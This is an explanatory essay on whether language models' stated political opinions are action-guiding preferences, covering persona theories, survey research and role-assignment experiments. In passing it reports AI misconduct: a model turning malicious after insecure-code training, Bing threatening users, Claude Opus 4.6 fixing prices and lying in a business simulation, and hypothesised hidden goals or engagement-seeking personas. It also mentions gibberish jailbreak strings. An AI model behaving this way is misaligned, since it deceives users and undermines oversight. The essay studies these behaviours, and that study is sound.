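# Whether the political opinions AI systems express are preferences they would act on

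## What separates an opinion from a preference that guides action

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often answer political questions in ways that lean recognisably to one side. Such an answer may only be text that fits the question, or it may reflect something that also affects the model's other work, such as how it summarises a bill or which sources it picks for a briefing. Anyone judging whether a model might try to influence an election on its own initiative needs to know which is true.

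Suppose a user asks a model whether the government should introduce a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases, and the model says it favours one. If a neighbour said this, most listeners would assume that the neighbour would say the same tomorrow, would choose the tax over at least some other climate policies, and might vote for a party that promised it. The model's reply does not justify making any of these assumptions about the model. Research on people suggests that such assumptions are less reliable than most listeners would think, even for the neighbour.

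### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, they train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large collection of human writing. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the one that did. Repeating this across the collection produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives the opening of an editorial, it will write the rest, whether the editorial supports a carbon tax or opposes one.

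The second stage turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample replies, then have people or other models compare pairs of replies, and adjust it to produce more of the kind the raters preferred. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used only models trained this way for its choice experiments, because a base model may not respond consistently when offered two options. This training makes one character, the assistant persona, the default speaker. Whether an opinion belongs to that character, to the model or to nobody is a separate question. On the simulator view it belongs to nobody, because the model produces many characters and has no opinions of its own. A political lean can enter at either stage, through the original texts, the sample replies or the raters' judgements.

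The text that a model receives is called the prompt. A business that offers a model to the public usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. An instruction to stay neutral on public policy can turn "I favour a carbon tax" into a polite refusal without any change to the model itself. Answers to the same prompt can also differ because the software usually draws each next fragment of text at random according to the model's probabilities, so researchers ask a question many times.

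A model that only chats can do little about a carbon tax except talk about it. An agent can do more because it is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Software runs the model in a loop: the model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Researchers can therefore observe an agent's actions as well as its words.

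### Five grades, from stance to goal

The reply about the carbon tax could reflect any of the following. Each row asks for more than the row before it.

| Grade | What it means for the carbon tax | What a researcher would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Stated stance | The model gives a position in favour. | One answer to one question. |
| Stance stable under rewording | The position does not depend on how the question runs. | The answer stays the same when the researcher rephrases the question, swaps the order of the options, or asks whether the government should reject the tax. |
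| Coherent ranking | The tax has a place in an order of outcomes. | The researcher offers outcomes two at a time, and the choices fit one order with few cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A). |
| Behaviour-guiding preference | The model's other work shifts in favour of the tax. | The shift appears in tasks where nobody asks for an opinion, and it is absent or reversed when the same task concerns a policy that the model ranks low. |
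| Goal-directed preference | The model acts to bring the tax about. | When the researcher blocks the usual route, or makes it counterproductive, the model finds another that serves the same outcome. |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. It may have learned a single reply about carbon taxes and repeat it however the question is worded. Its answer then has high paraphrase robustness, the degree to which an answer stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. But the model may still have no consistent ranking of a carbon tax against other policies. It could choose the carbon tax over a wind power subsidy, the subsidy over an income tax cut, and the income tax cut over the carbon tax.

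A model's answers to questions can form a coherent ranking that doesn't affect its other behaviour. Researchers often obtain rankings by forced choice, where the model must pick one of the listed answers and its choice has no consequences. When the same model later summarises a budget report, the report and the user's instructions may determine the content of every sentence, and the ranking may have no effect on the summary.

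Behaviour that consistently favours a policy is easy to mistake for pursuit of that policy as a goal. An agent that prepares briefings for a legislator might keep adding a favourable paragraph on carbon taxes. This is output slant, a systematic political lean in what a model writes or recommends, whatever its cause. The model may simply have learned the pattern from documents about climate policy, which often contain such a paragraph. Suppose the agent then learns that this legislator votes against anything a briefing seems to promote. An agent that was only repeating a learned pattern would probably keep the paragraph, while one that aimed to get the tax passed would remove it, or perhaps write something critical. One such change would not be enough to show that the agent has this goal, because it might only be adjusting to the reader's taste. A researcher would need to test the agent with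 several different obstacles and compare the results with those for policies that the model ranks low.

Each grade demands more than the last, but a model may not acquire them in order. Its summaries could favor carbon taxes even while its direct choices are inconsistent. To attribute that slant to a preference, a researcher would want evidence that the model's ranking predicts the direction of the slant on many issues, and that the slant changes when further training changes the ranking.

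### Two measures: rank correlation and win rate

A correlation coefficient, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other explains, so a correlation of .30 explains only 9 per cent of the variation.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, but it is weak evidence when the list is short. Spearman's version, a common one, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a model's stated ranking of five climate policies matches the ranking implied by its choices in concrete cases, except that the first and second policies are swapped, and so are the fourth and fifth. Four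 policies have each moved by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Although this looks like strong agreement, 8 of the 120 possible orders of five items would score 0.8 or better, so a random order would do as well about one time in fifteen.

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that an option wins. If the carbon tax is compared with four other policies ten times each and the model picks it 30 times out of 40, its win rate is 75 per cent. Win rates make it easy to rank options, but they can hide the pattern of choices between pairs. A model that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A gives each option a win rate of 50 per cent, and so does a model that picks at random, so we need the results for each pair to tell the two models apart.

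### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have long distinguished what people say they want from what they choose. A stated preference comes from a survey answer, while an observer infers a revealed preference from choices, such as which job someone takes.

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes older accounts of choice in which preference comes first and explains the choice. In revealed preference theory, choice comes first and the preference ordering is only a formal representation of it. Under that theory, a language model whose choices fit one ordering has a preference by definition, but nothing follows about its behaviour elsewhere. A preference that guides action is a preference in the older sense, because it has to explain something the model does.

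Abdel Haq and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that people's choices reveal their values better than their words do. People may say that relationships matter more to them than income and still take the better-paid job. But people can fail to act on their values because of inattention or weak self-control, as when someone who thinks life is priceless does not fasten a seatbelt. Choices also reflect many influences at once. Dangerous jobs pay more, but they differ from safe jobs in other ways that a researcher cannot see, so the extra pay is a poor measure of how workers value the risk.

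An agent that picks a source favourable to a carbon tax may have picked it because it was first on the list, the longest, or the closest to the wording of its instructions, rather than because of the source's support for the tax. Many tests meant to find a model's revealed preferences describe a scenario in writing and then ask what to do. The model's choice in such a test is another answer to a prompt, so it is closer to a stated preference than the term "revealed preferences" suggests.

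People's choices do not always fit a single ranking, even when researchers can observe them cleanly. Economists used to assume that preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed in choice. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that behavioural research has found systematic violations of consistency and of independence from irrelevant features. One famous violation is the preference reversal. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* recounts gambling studies by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which participants chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Few would conclude from these reversals that the participants did not care about money.

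### How people do on the same tests

In the best-known comparison of words and deeds, from 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, the group visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask whether each would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no and one said yes. Another 128 establishments that the couple had not visited gave similar answers.

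LaPiere's study has well-known weaknesses. The manager who answered the letter may not have been the clerk at the desk, and the letter did not describe the people the clerk met, a well-dressed couple with a white companion. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) add in *Attitudes versus actions* that readers commonly misinterpret the result. LaPiere considered an attitude a tendency to act, so they place the gap he found between that tendency and the answers to a questionnaire. He complained that attitudes as researchers measured them were "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in Sechrest, 2010, *Not all attitudes are created equal*). A language model's answer to a multiple-choice question about a carbon tax is a similar kind of response.

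Later studies mostly confirmed the gap between attitudes and actions. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating, let them mark their own tests, and found almost no relation between their attitudes and how much they cheated. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes Allan Wicker's 1969 review of such studies, which reported that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above .30 and often near zero. Wicker doubted that stable underlying attitudes existed.

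That conclusion went too far, for a reason that also matters when testing a model. Researchers had been checking a general attitude against a single act, but a person devoted to a church may give it time and never money. When Fishbein and Ajzen asked people in 1974 about 100 religious behaviours, general attitudes to religion predicted most of the single behaviours poorly but correlated between .61 and .71 with the total. Asking about the specific behaviour also improves prediction. *Attitudes and Behaviour* summarises a 1979 study of married women in which attitude to birth control in general correlated only .08 with use of the contraceptive pill over the next two years, while attitude to using the pill during those two years correlated .57.

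Ajzen and colleagues' principle of compatibility holds that for an attitude to predict behaviour, the two must match in action, target, context and time. A researcher who asks a model about carbon taxes in general and then looks at one briefing it writes should expect only a weak relation between the answer and the briefing, even if the model has a preference. A fairer test would look at many tasks, or ask about the specific task the model will perform.

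People do not reliably pass the earlier tests either. A panel study asked the same American voters the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. For the most abstract item, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which one group never changed its mind and everyone else answered at random. Later survey researchers have suggested instead that the questions may have been unreliable, or that people may hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind.

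Answers were considerably more stable among people who had shown an interest in the particular issue. So a voter could answer at random about housing policy and still have firm views on school desegregation, which a test on housing alone would have missed. The same could be true of a language model, so a failed test on carbon taxes leaves open whether the model has political preferences on other issues. People vote, donate and campaign for years, which is separate evidence that some of their political preferences are real, but researchers still have to find such evidence for a model.

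## Whose opinion is it: the model's, a character's or nobody's

When a language model expresses a political opinion, it is uncertain whether the opinion is the model's own. Pollsters don't have this problem with voters, though they may doubt that a voter's answer is stable. The same model may favour a carbon tax when a user asks it directly and oppose one when the user asks it to speak as an oil executive. Anyone who wants to know the model's political preference has to decide which answer counts, if either does.

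### The simulator view

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra, the things it simulates. The same year, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas described how a model that predicts text well has to represent the beliefs and aims of whoever might be writing it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed janus's idea into an account of chatbots.

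A chatbot's system prompt describes a helpful assistant and may include a sample exchange. The model continues this text, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. The conversation then adds to this character or overwrites it, so a user can lead the model into playing a very different one. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that fiction is full of rejected lovers and rogue computers, which gives a model many such characters to play.

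They add that a model never settles on a single character, so it is not much like an actor who has studied one role. When a chatbot is asked to choose the object in a game of twenty questions, it gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without committing to an object, and at the end names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. Shanahan and his co-authors think the same holds for the character, so that at any moment many possible speakers are consistent with the conversation so far. Some of those speakers might favour a carbon tax and others might not, in which case the answer a user receives depends partly on a random draw.

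On this view the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", and only the characters can appear to have them. So a user who tricks a chatbot into a partisan rant has found another character that the training text can support. The rant doesn't reveal the chatbot's real politics, because there is no true voice underneath the characters.

This account has two limits. Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on the base model, while nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about politics is talking to a model that has been through the second stage of training. They also acknowledge that a model could settle on an object in twenty questions by writing it down in hidden notes. Many current models write such notes before they answer, so a stance could at least stay fixed within one conversation.

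### A character with preferences of its own

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to models that have had the second stage of training. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they present the idea as a common one that needed a name and a survey of its evidence. They propose that in the first stage of training a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. The second stage works like evidence about which of these characters the assistant is. Each sample reply makes the characters who would have given that reply more probable and the others less so. This leaves a narrower range of possible assistants, which the text of a particular conversation narrows further.

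"The Persona Selection Model" attributes beliefs, values and goals to the assistant persona, much as a reader says that a character in a novel wants a promotion, but not to the network that produces the text. "Claude favours a carbon tax" could then be true of the character. It would also be useful to know, because the character's traits largely determine what the system does in new situations. So on this view, unlike the simulator view, the character can hold the opinion, and the opinion may be a preference that guides behaviour.

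The first of three sources of evidence is what models learn from narrow training. Researchers trained a model to insert unrequested security flaws into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. Marks and his co-authors explain both results by asking what sort of person would produce the training examples. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than average to be malicious. When researchers kept the same flawed code but had the user ask for the flaws, the model's behavior did not change more widely, since writing bad code on request is no sign of malice.

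The same reasoning gives a prediction about politics. If developers trained a model on replies that always used one party's vocabulary for taxes, the model might also move towards that party's positions on immigration or schools, because people who talk that way about taxes often hold those positions. A model could therefore acquire a political stance that nobody trained it to take.

Most of these results were known before Marks and his co-authors explained them, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. If training on insecure code had changed nothing else about the model, someone could have explained that too, by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well. With the bird names, the opposite result would have been harder to explain, because few people today use them. Predictions that researchers published before running the experiment would be stronger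 support.

Claude models have also talked as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. No sensible training procedure would reward such claims, but we would expect them if the assistant persona borrows from human characters.

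Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, saying roughly that it should avoid revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and his co-authors think it extremely implausible that training had given Claude this goal, and suggest that the model filled the gap with something that fictional AIs want. A model that "confesses" to wanting a particular party to win may likewise be completing a familiar plot, so the confession alone would be poor evidence of a political goal.

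The third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Features found in a base model mostly still work after the second stage of training. One team that studied the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o found a feature that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Another team found a direction in the network's activity that separates assistant-like speakers from others. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the model away from the assistant end.

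This is the most persuasive part of the case, because researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature and watch the behaviour change, but it is still incomplete. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from the first stage may be the easiest to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate their share. Some features appear only after the second stage, though in one study they made up less than 1 per cent.

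Some behaviour does not look like that of any character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its private reasoning that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Researchers can also find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which nobody would expect to work on a person. Marks and his co-authors attribute these cases to the limits of the model, which simulates the assistant badly. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a model supports a carbon tax in one reply and condemns it in the next, the assistant persona may have no firm view, or it may have one that the model portrays badly, and the theory is compatible with both.

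### Whether anything stands behind the character

Even if the assistant persona has preferences, something else in the system might have them too. Marks and his co-authors describe agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred states. That is close to a goal-directed preference. They do not claim to know whether all of the system's agency belongs to the persona.

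At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction. It holds that the network is an agent with alien goals of its own, which presents itself as a friendly assistant for as long as that is useful. If so, an audit of the assistant persona's politics would reveal little, because the network could override the persona when it mattered. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system and the persona is like a program running on it. The network makes the persona's behaviour possible but does not steer it towards anything.

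An intermediate possibility is what Marks and his co-authors call a router, a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention. It would then play a conservative for conservative users and a socialist for socialist users, and each user might think the model shared their views. None of the characters would be trying to please anyone, and the goal of keeping users engaged would belong to the router. A researcher who interviewed the characters about their politics could miss that goal completely.

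One experiment addresses the dispute fairly directly. The researchers wrote a message, in the user's voice, announcing a coin flip to choose between two tasks. In one version, heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had preferred in earlier tests, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, the model gave a substantially higher probability to the side that led to its preferred task. The base model it came from typically stayed near 50 per cent for each side.

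A neutral predictor would have no reason to favour either side of a coin, and the assistant persona was not speaking. So the second stage of training had spread the persona's preferences beyond its own lines. On the shoggoth picture, the network itself has absorbed those preferences. On the operating-system picture, the persona's traits now affect all of the model's text. The network may also have learned to write stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. Researchers could run the same test with election results in place of tasks. A positive result would show that a political preference affects more than the assistant's own replies, but not that the model would work to bring about the outcome it predicts.

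Other observations favour the operating-system picture. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. An agent with settled goals would presumably keep them whatever the format, but outside chats the trained models mostly show no more sign of such goals than base models do. Marks and his co-authors also expect training to reuse characters the network can already simulate, because this is easier than building a new agent from scratch.

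However, networks that began with random settings and saw no human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character to draw on. The second stage of training has more room to do this as it grows. Marks and his co-authors report that their account of assistants did not seem to get worse during 2025, when that stage grew substantially, but this is an impression from working with the systems rather than a measurement. They say they are unsure which view is right, and their evidence does not settle the question.

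### Self-models that have to fit the facts

Both the simulator view and the persona selection model treat characters as roughly interchangeable. A network could play John F. Kennedy just as it plays an AI assistant, and developers happen to have chosen the assistant. *role playing vs self modelling*, a blog post responding to a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, disputes this. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would soon find that it could not walk anywhere or sign a cheque, that it was fluent in every common programming language, and that people kept sending it code to fix. A model that took itself to be an AI assistant would meet users, files and software tools, much as it would expect.

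On this argument, the developers' choice is only one source of a model's picture of itself. Models also read a great deal about language models during training, and they get results from their actions, such as an error when a program they wrote fails to run. They may even gain some information from their own internal states. All of this favours an accurate, coherent self-model, so the assistant persona may be more deeply fixed than a role in a play. The post's author thinks it would be hard to train a model on large amounts of coding work and have it believe it was a president from the 1960s, though nobody appears to have tried.

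The post concedes that evidence leaves many traits open, and political values are probably among them. A model can learn from a failed program that it made a mistake, but the error message is not evidence for or against a carbon tax. Facts about the tax's effect on emissions can constrain a model's answers, but how it weighs emissions against fuel bills depends much more on what its developers and raters rewarded. So even if a model has an accurate and stable picture of itself as an AI, its politics could be easy to change.

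### What each view predicts for a political stance

These accounts imply different predictions about the carbon tax answer when the context changes. Their proponents did not write about politics in this detail, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their general claims.

| View | A new system prompt | An assigned character | A long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator view | The stance follows whichever speaker the new text makes likely. | The character's stance replaces the old one, apart from any lean in the training text as a whole. | The stance drifts as the conversation redefines the speaker. |
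| Persona selection model, with an operating system beneath | The assistant persona's stance holds unless the prompt changes what the assistant is like. | The stance moves, perhaps with traces of the assistant persona's own view, and returns when the role ends. | The stance holds during ordinary work and weakens if the conversation draws the model away from the assistant persona. |
| Masked shoggoth | The stated stance may change while the hidden preference does not. | Characters who should disagree may all lean slightly the same way, or may play their parts perfectly until something is at stake. | The preference persists and can surface when there is a chance to act on it. |
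| Self-model shaped by evidence | The model goes on treating itself as an AI, but its politics can move. | The model can play the part, and its politics move more easily than its beliefs about what it is. | Contact with facts corrects errors about what the model is, and does little to fix its values. |

If a model's political answers changed a lot when it was assigned a character, that would count against the idea that it has one political stance which it always expresses. A lean that remains under every character is harder to interpret, because it could come from a hidden preference, the assistant persona carrying over into the characters, the training text, or the model's failure to play the characters well.

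### Assigning characters and measuring their politics

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues told seven models to answer as each of 200,000 characters. Each character came from a short synthetic description, such as a French filmmaker with an interest in cultural diplomacy or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Anyone can download the models, which belong to the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Zephyr families. Four had 7 to 8 billion parameters and three had 70 billion or more. As each character, the models responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a much-debated forced-choice questionnaire that gives a score from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers then repeated the exercise twice, once with the label "right-authoritarian" added to every description and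 once with "left-libertarian", for a total of more than 260 million answers.

Without the labels, most characters in every model landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but their positions varied. The characters played by the smallest Qwen model covered about 14 per cent of the compass's area, and those played by the largest Llama model about 49 per cent. In line with familiar associations, characters with a business theme tended to be further right on economics and those with a history theme further left. Much of the difference came from a few statements on matters such as corporate regulation and the sale of drinking water. Some descriptions contained political hints, so the subject of a character's work may not explain all of the difference.

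Adding the labels produced the average shifts below. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authority.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
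| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Two words moved the large models about a third of the length of the social axis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a questionnaire score is a fixed property of the model. The models started in the left-libertarian quarter and had less room to move left, so the mostly larger shifts to the right do not show that they were easier to move in that direction.

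Three of the small models moved right on economics when told to be left-libertarian, while all the large models moved in the direction they were told to. The small models may connect the word "libertarian" with free markets and handle the combination with "left" badly. That is a simpler explanation than a hidden preference for free markets, which seems unlikely given where the three models' other answers fell. It would also fit the persona selection model's claim that apparently odd behaviour is sometimes a poor performance of a character, though the experiment did not test for it.

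The lean that remained without labels does not show whose preference it was. A researcher would need to know how real coaches of that kind answer the same questions before saying that a model had tilted the athletics coach to the left, and Bernardelle and colleagues do not claim that their synthetic people represent any population. Most of the systems they used were also older and smaller than the ones people now consult. A limited check with GPT-5.1, a commercial model, found shifts in similar directions, but they do not base any general claim on it.

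An experiment on moral values seems at first to suggest the opposite. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, had seven models play characters with random combinations of age, sex, religion, occupation, country and other details, and answer two standard questionnaires on morals and values. They ran the test with three separate sets of 200 characters. On average, about 60 per cent of the answers to a question were the same one of the six options, even though the characters differed.

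They measured this concentration with an inertia index, I = 1 − H/log₂6, where H, the entropy of the answers, measures how widely they spread. The index is 0 when all six options are equally common and 1 when every character picks the same one. If the characters split evenly between two options, H is 1 and the index is about 0.61. On the moral questionnaire, fairness scored 0.50 and avoiding harm 0.46, and about nine answers in ten fell on two neighbouring options. Loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity scored between 0.17 and 0.20. Answers on those three also differed more from the ones the models gave with no character assigned.

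Lee and his co-authors conclude that some values are deeply embedded in the models, but part of their evidence is weaker than it appears. They stress that the three sets of characters gave almost identical results, with average correlations above .99. But the average over 200 random people would be much the same each time even if each person's details changed the answer a great deal. A model can also give concentrated answers without resisting its role. Most people, whatever their age, religion or job, would agree that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, so a model that played its characters perfectly would show high inertia on that item. Changing the order of the items also moved the scores for harm and authority much closer to zero, although they kept the same sign.

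The models did adjust their answers to the character on values where real people differ more. In three models that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the average score for valuing tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious characters to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, on a six-point scale. Religion had only a small effect on concern for the welfare of all people, and the character's sex had almost no effect on any value. Stereotypes about religious people may account for some of the difference on tradition.

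The two sets of results are compatible. A random job and nationality are weak evidence of a person's politics, so a model has little reason to change its usual answer and mostly stays near it, whereas an explicit political label is strong evidence and the answers follow it. A carbon tax involves harm, where the models in the moral experiment moved least, but it also involves the role of government, where opinions vary widely and an assigned character is likely to matter. Both experiments asked their questions one at a time, so they did not test whether an hour of friendly argument can gradually change the stance of an assistant persona that nobody has told to play a part.

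### When role-play sends real emails

A political stance that comes and goes with the character, as in these results, may be only a performance, but it could still lead a model to interfere in an election. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out in 2023 that a role-played character can affect the world through the user, or through tools such as email. Once it does, they wrote, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot".

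In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) discussed an assistant that forms plans for a user and carries them out. Although "real emails are sent, real items are purchased," he held that such an agent has no needs or desires of its own, not even a desire to help. But an email that gives the wrong date for an election misleads its recipient whether the sender is an agent with real convictions or a model playing a party activist.

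Characters can also be capable and unscrupulous. In a simulation that Marks and his co-authors describe, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The researchers gave it that goal, so the simulation doesn't show whether a model would pursue a political goal that nobody had given it. Finding that out requires testing what the model does when it meets an obstacle.

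A character may also outlast the conversation it appears in. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts the view that a mind belongs to a single conversation with the view that it belongs to a persona the model sustains across many. The second view depends on the model's possible characters falling into distinct regions with natural boundaries, which researchers have not established. Either way, if a million voters consult the same model with the same system prompt, they will mostly meet the same assistant persona and be exposed to any political lean it has.

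How a political preference could be removed depends on whose it is. If a business has told its chatbot to play a partisan, deleting the instruction should be enough. If the assistant persona itself has a political lean, its developers would have to retrain the model. If the preference belonged to something behind the persona, retraining might change only what the persona says.

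## Does the stance survive rewording

If the assistant persona has a view on carbon taxes, it should give the same view whether the user asks "What is your opinion of a carbon tax?" or "How do you perceive a carbon tax?", because neither question asks the model to play a different character. Yet rewordings this small have shifted some models' political scores a lot and reversed their answers to particular statements. Other models, including several recent ones, have stayed on the same side of most issues.

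### How researchers run the test

A researcher takes statements that a respondent can accept or reject, called propositions, and writes several paraphrases of each. Keeping the meaning constant is difficult. "A tax on carbon" and "a charge on polluters" can describe the same policy, but the second suggests a reason to support it. Software can produce paraphrases in bulk, and *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes making 50 for each question from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire.

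The layout of the answers has to vary too, because a model may favour the first option, or the letter A, whatever the option means. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, balanced four layouts: the usual one, one with the answers in reverse order, one with the answer labels reversed, and one with both changes. A model that always picks the first option then agrees as often as it disagrees, so its choices cancel out. Reversing the question is another useful check, because a model that agrees both that the government should introduce a carbon tax and that it should reject one may just have a habit of agreeing.

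The researcher then gives the model each exact prompt many times. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. At zero, the software always picks the most probable option, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones.

This gives two kinds of variation to separate. For a proposition that the model can only accept or reject, let p_k be the share of "agree" answers to wording k, and let p̄ be the average of those shares over K wordings. Then

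p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/K) Σ p_k(1 − p_k) + (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

The left side is the total variation in the answers. The first term on the right is the variation among repeated answers to the same wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. Debevc and colleagues split the variation in whole questionnaire scores the same way.

### Two models that agree 60 per cent of the time

Suppose a researcher writes ten paraphrases of the proposition that the government should introduce a carbon tax, and asks two models to respond to each paraphrase twenty times. Suppose also that each model agrees in 120 of its 200 answers.

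| | Wavering model | Wording-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" answers | 12 of 20 on every wording | 20 of 20 on six wordings, 0 of 20 on four |
| Overall agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two answers to the same wording match | 52% | 100% |
| Chance that answers to two different wordings match | 52% | 47% |
| Variation among repeated answers | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variation between wordings | 0 | 0.24 |

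The wavering model is close to undecided but leans slightly towards the tax. A researcher who wrote ten other paraphrases would probably find the same lean, but a user can infer very little from one answer about the next.

The wording-dependent model answers firmly, but which side it takes depends on how the question is phrased. Its 60 per cent depends on the researcher's list, and would have been 80 per cent if eight of the ten paraphrases had been of the kind it accepts. Before attributing a preference to this model, the researcher would have to find out how the six wordings differ from the four. If the four all mention fuel bills, they were not true paraphrases, and the model may have a consistent concern about cost. If they differ only in saying "thoughts" where the others say "view", the answer depends on something unrelated to the tax. The model could still show a steady slant in practice,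 because a business that used one of the phrasings in its system prompt would give every customer the same firm answer.

Most real results would fall between these two. A model that agreed 90 per cent of the time on five wordings and 30 per cent on the other five would also average 60 per cent, with 0.15 of the variance coming from repetition and 0.09 from wording. A real wavering model would not agree exactly twelve times on every wording, so chance alone would create a variance of about 0.012 between wordings, which the researcher has to subtract.

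With only one answer per wording, the researcher cannot separate the two kinds of variation. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this, because a model with a 51 per cent chance of agreeing on one wording and 49 per cent on another would then appear to reverse its position completely. When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature for four fairly large models, the total instability stayed roughly the same, but more of it appeared as sensitivity to the prompt.

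### The Political Compass Test

Many of these experiments use the Political Compass Test, the questionnaire that Bernardelle and colleagues gave to their assigned characters. It has been online since 2001, and its statements cover the economy, the respondent's country, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. Examples include "the freer the market, the freer the people" and the claim that all authority should be questioned. The respondent chooses between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

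The test's owners do not publish the formula that turns these choices into an economic and a social score, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restraining monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per statement and the social score by 0.47, so a few unstable answers about economics can noticeably shift a model's economic score.

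The formula also gives political scores to answer patterns with no political content. A model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score about zero on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks fairly authoritarian. A model that answered at random would land near the centre on average. A score near the centre may therefore reflect moderate views, strong views that cancel out, or an inability to follow the questions. The smallest model Debevc and colleagues tested, a 1-billion-parameter model, scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed left exactly as often as random guesses would.

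### The founding critique

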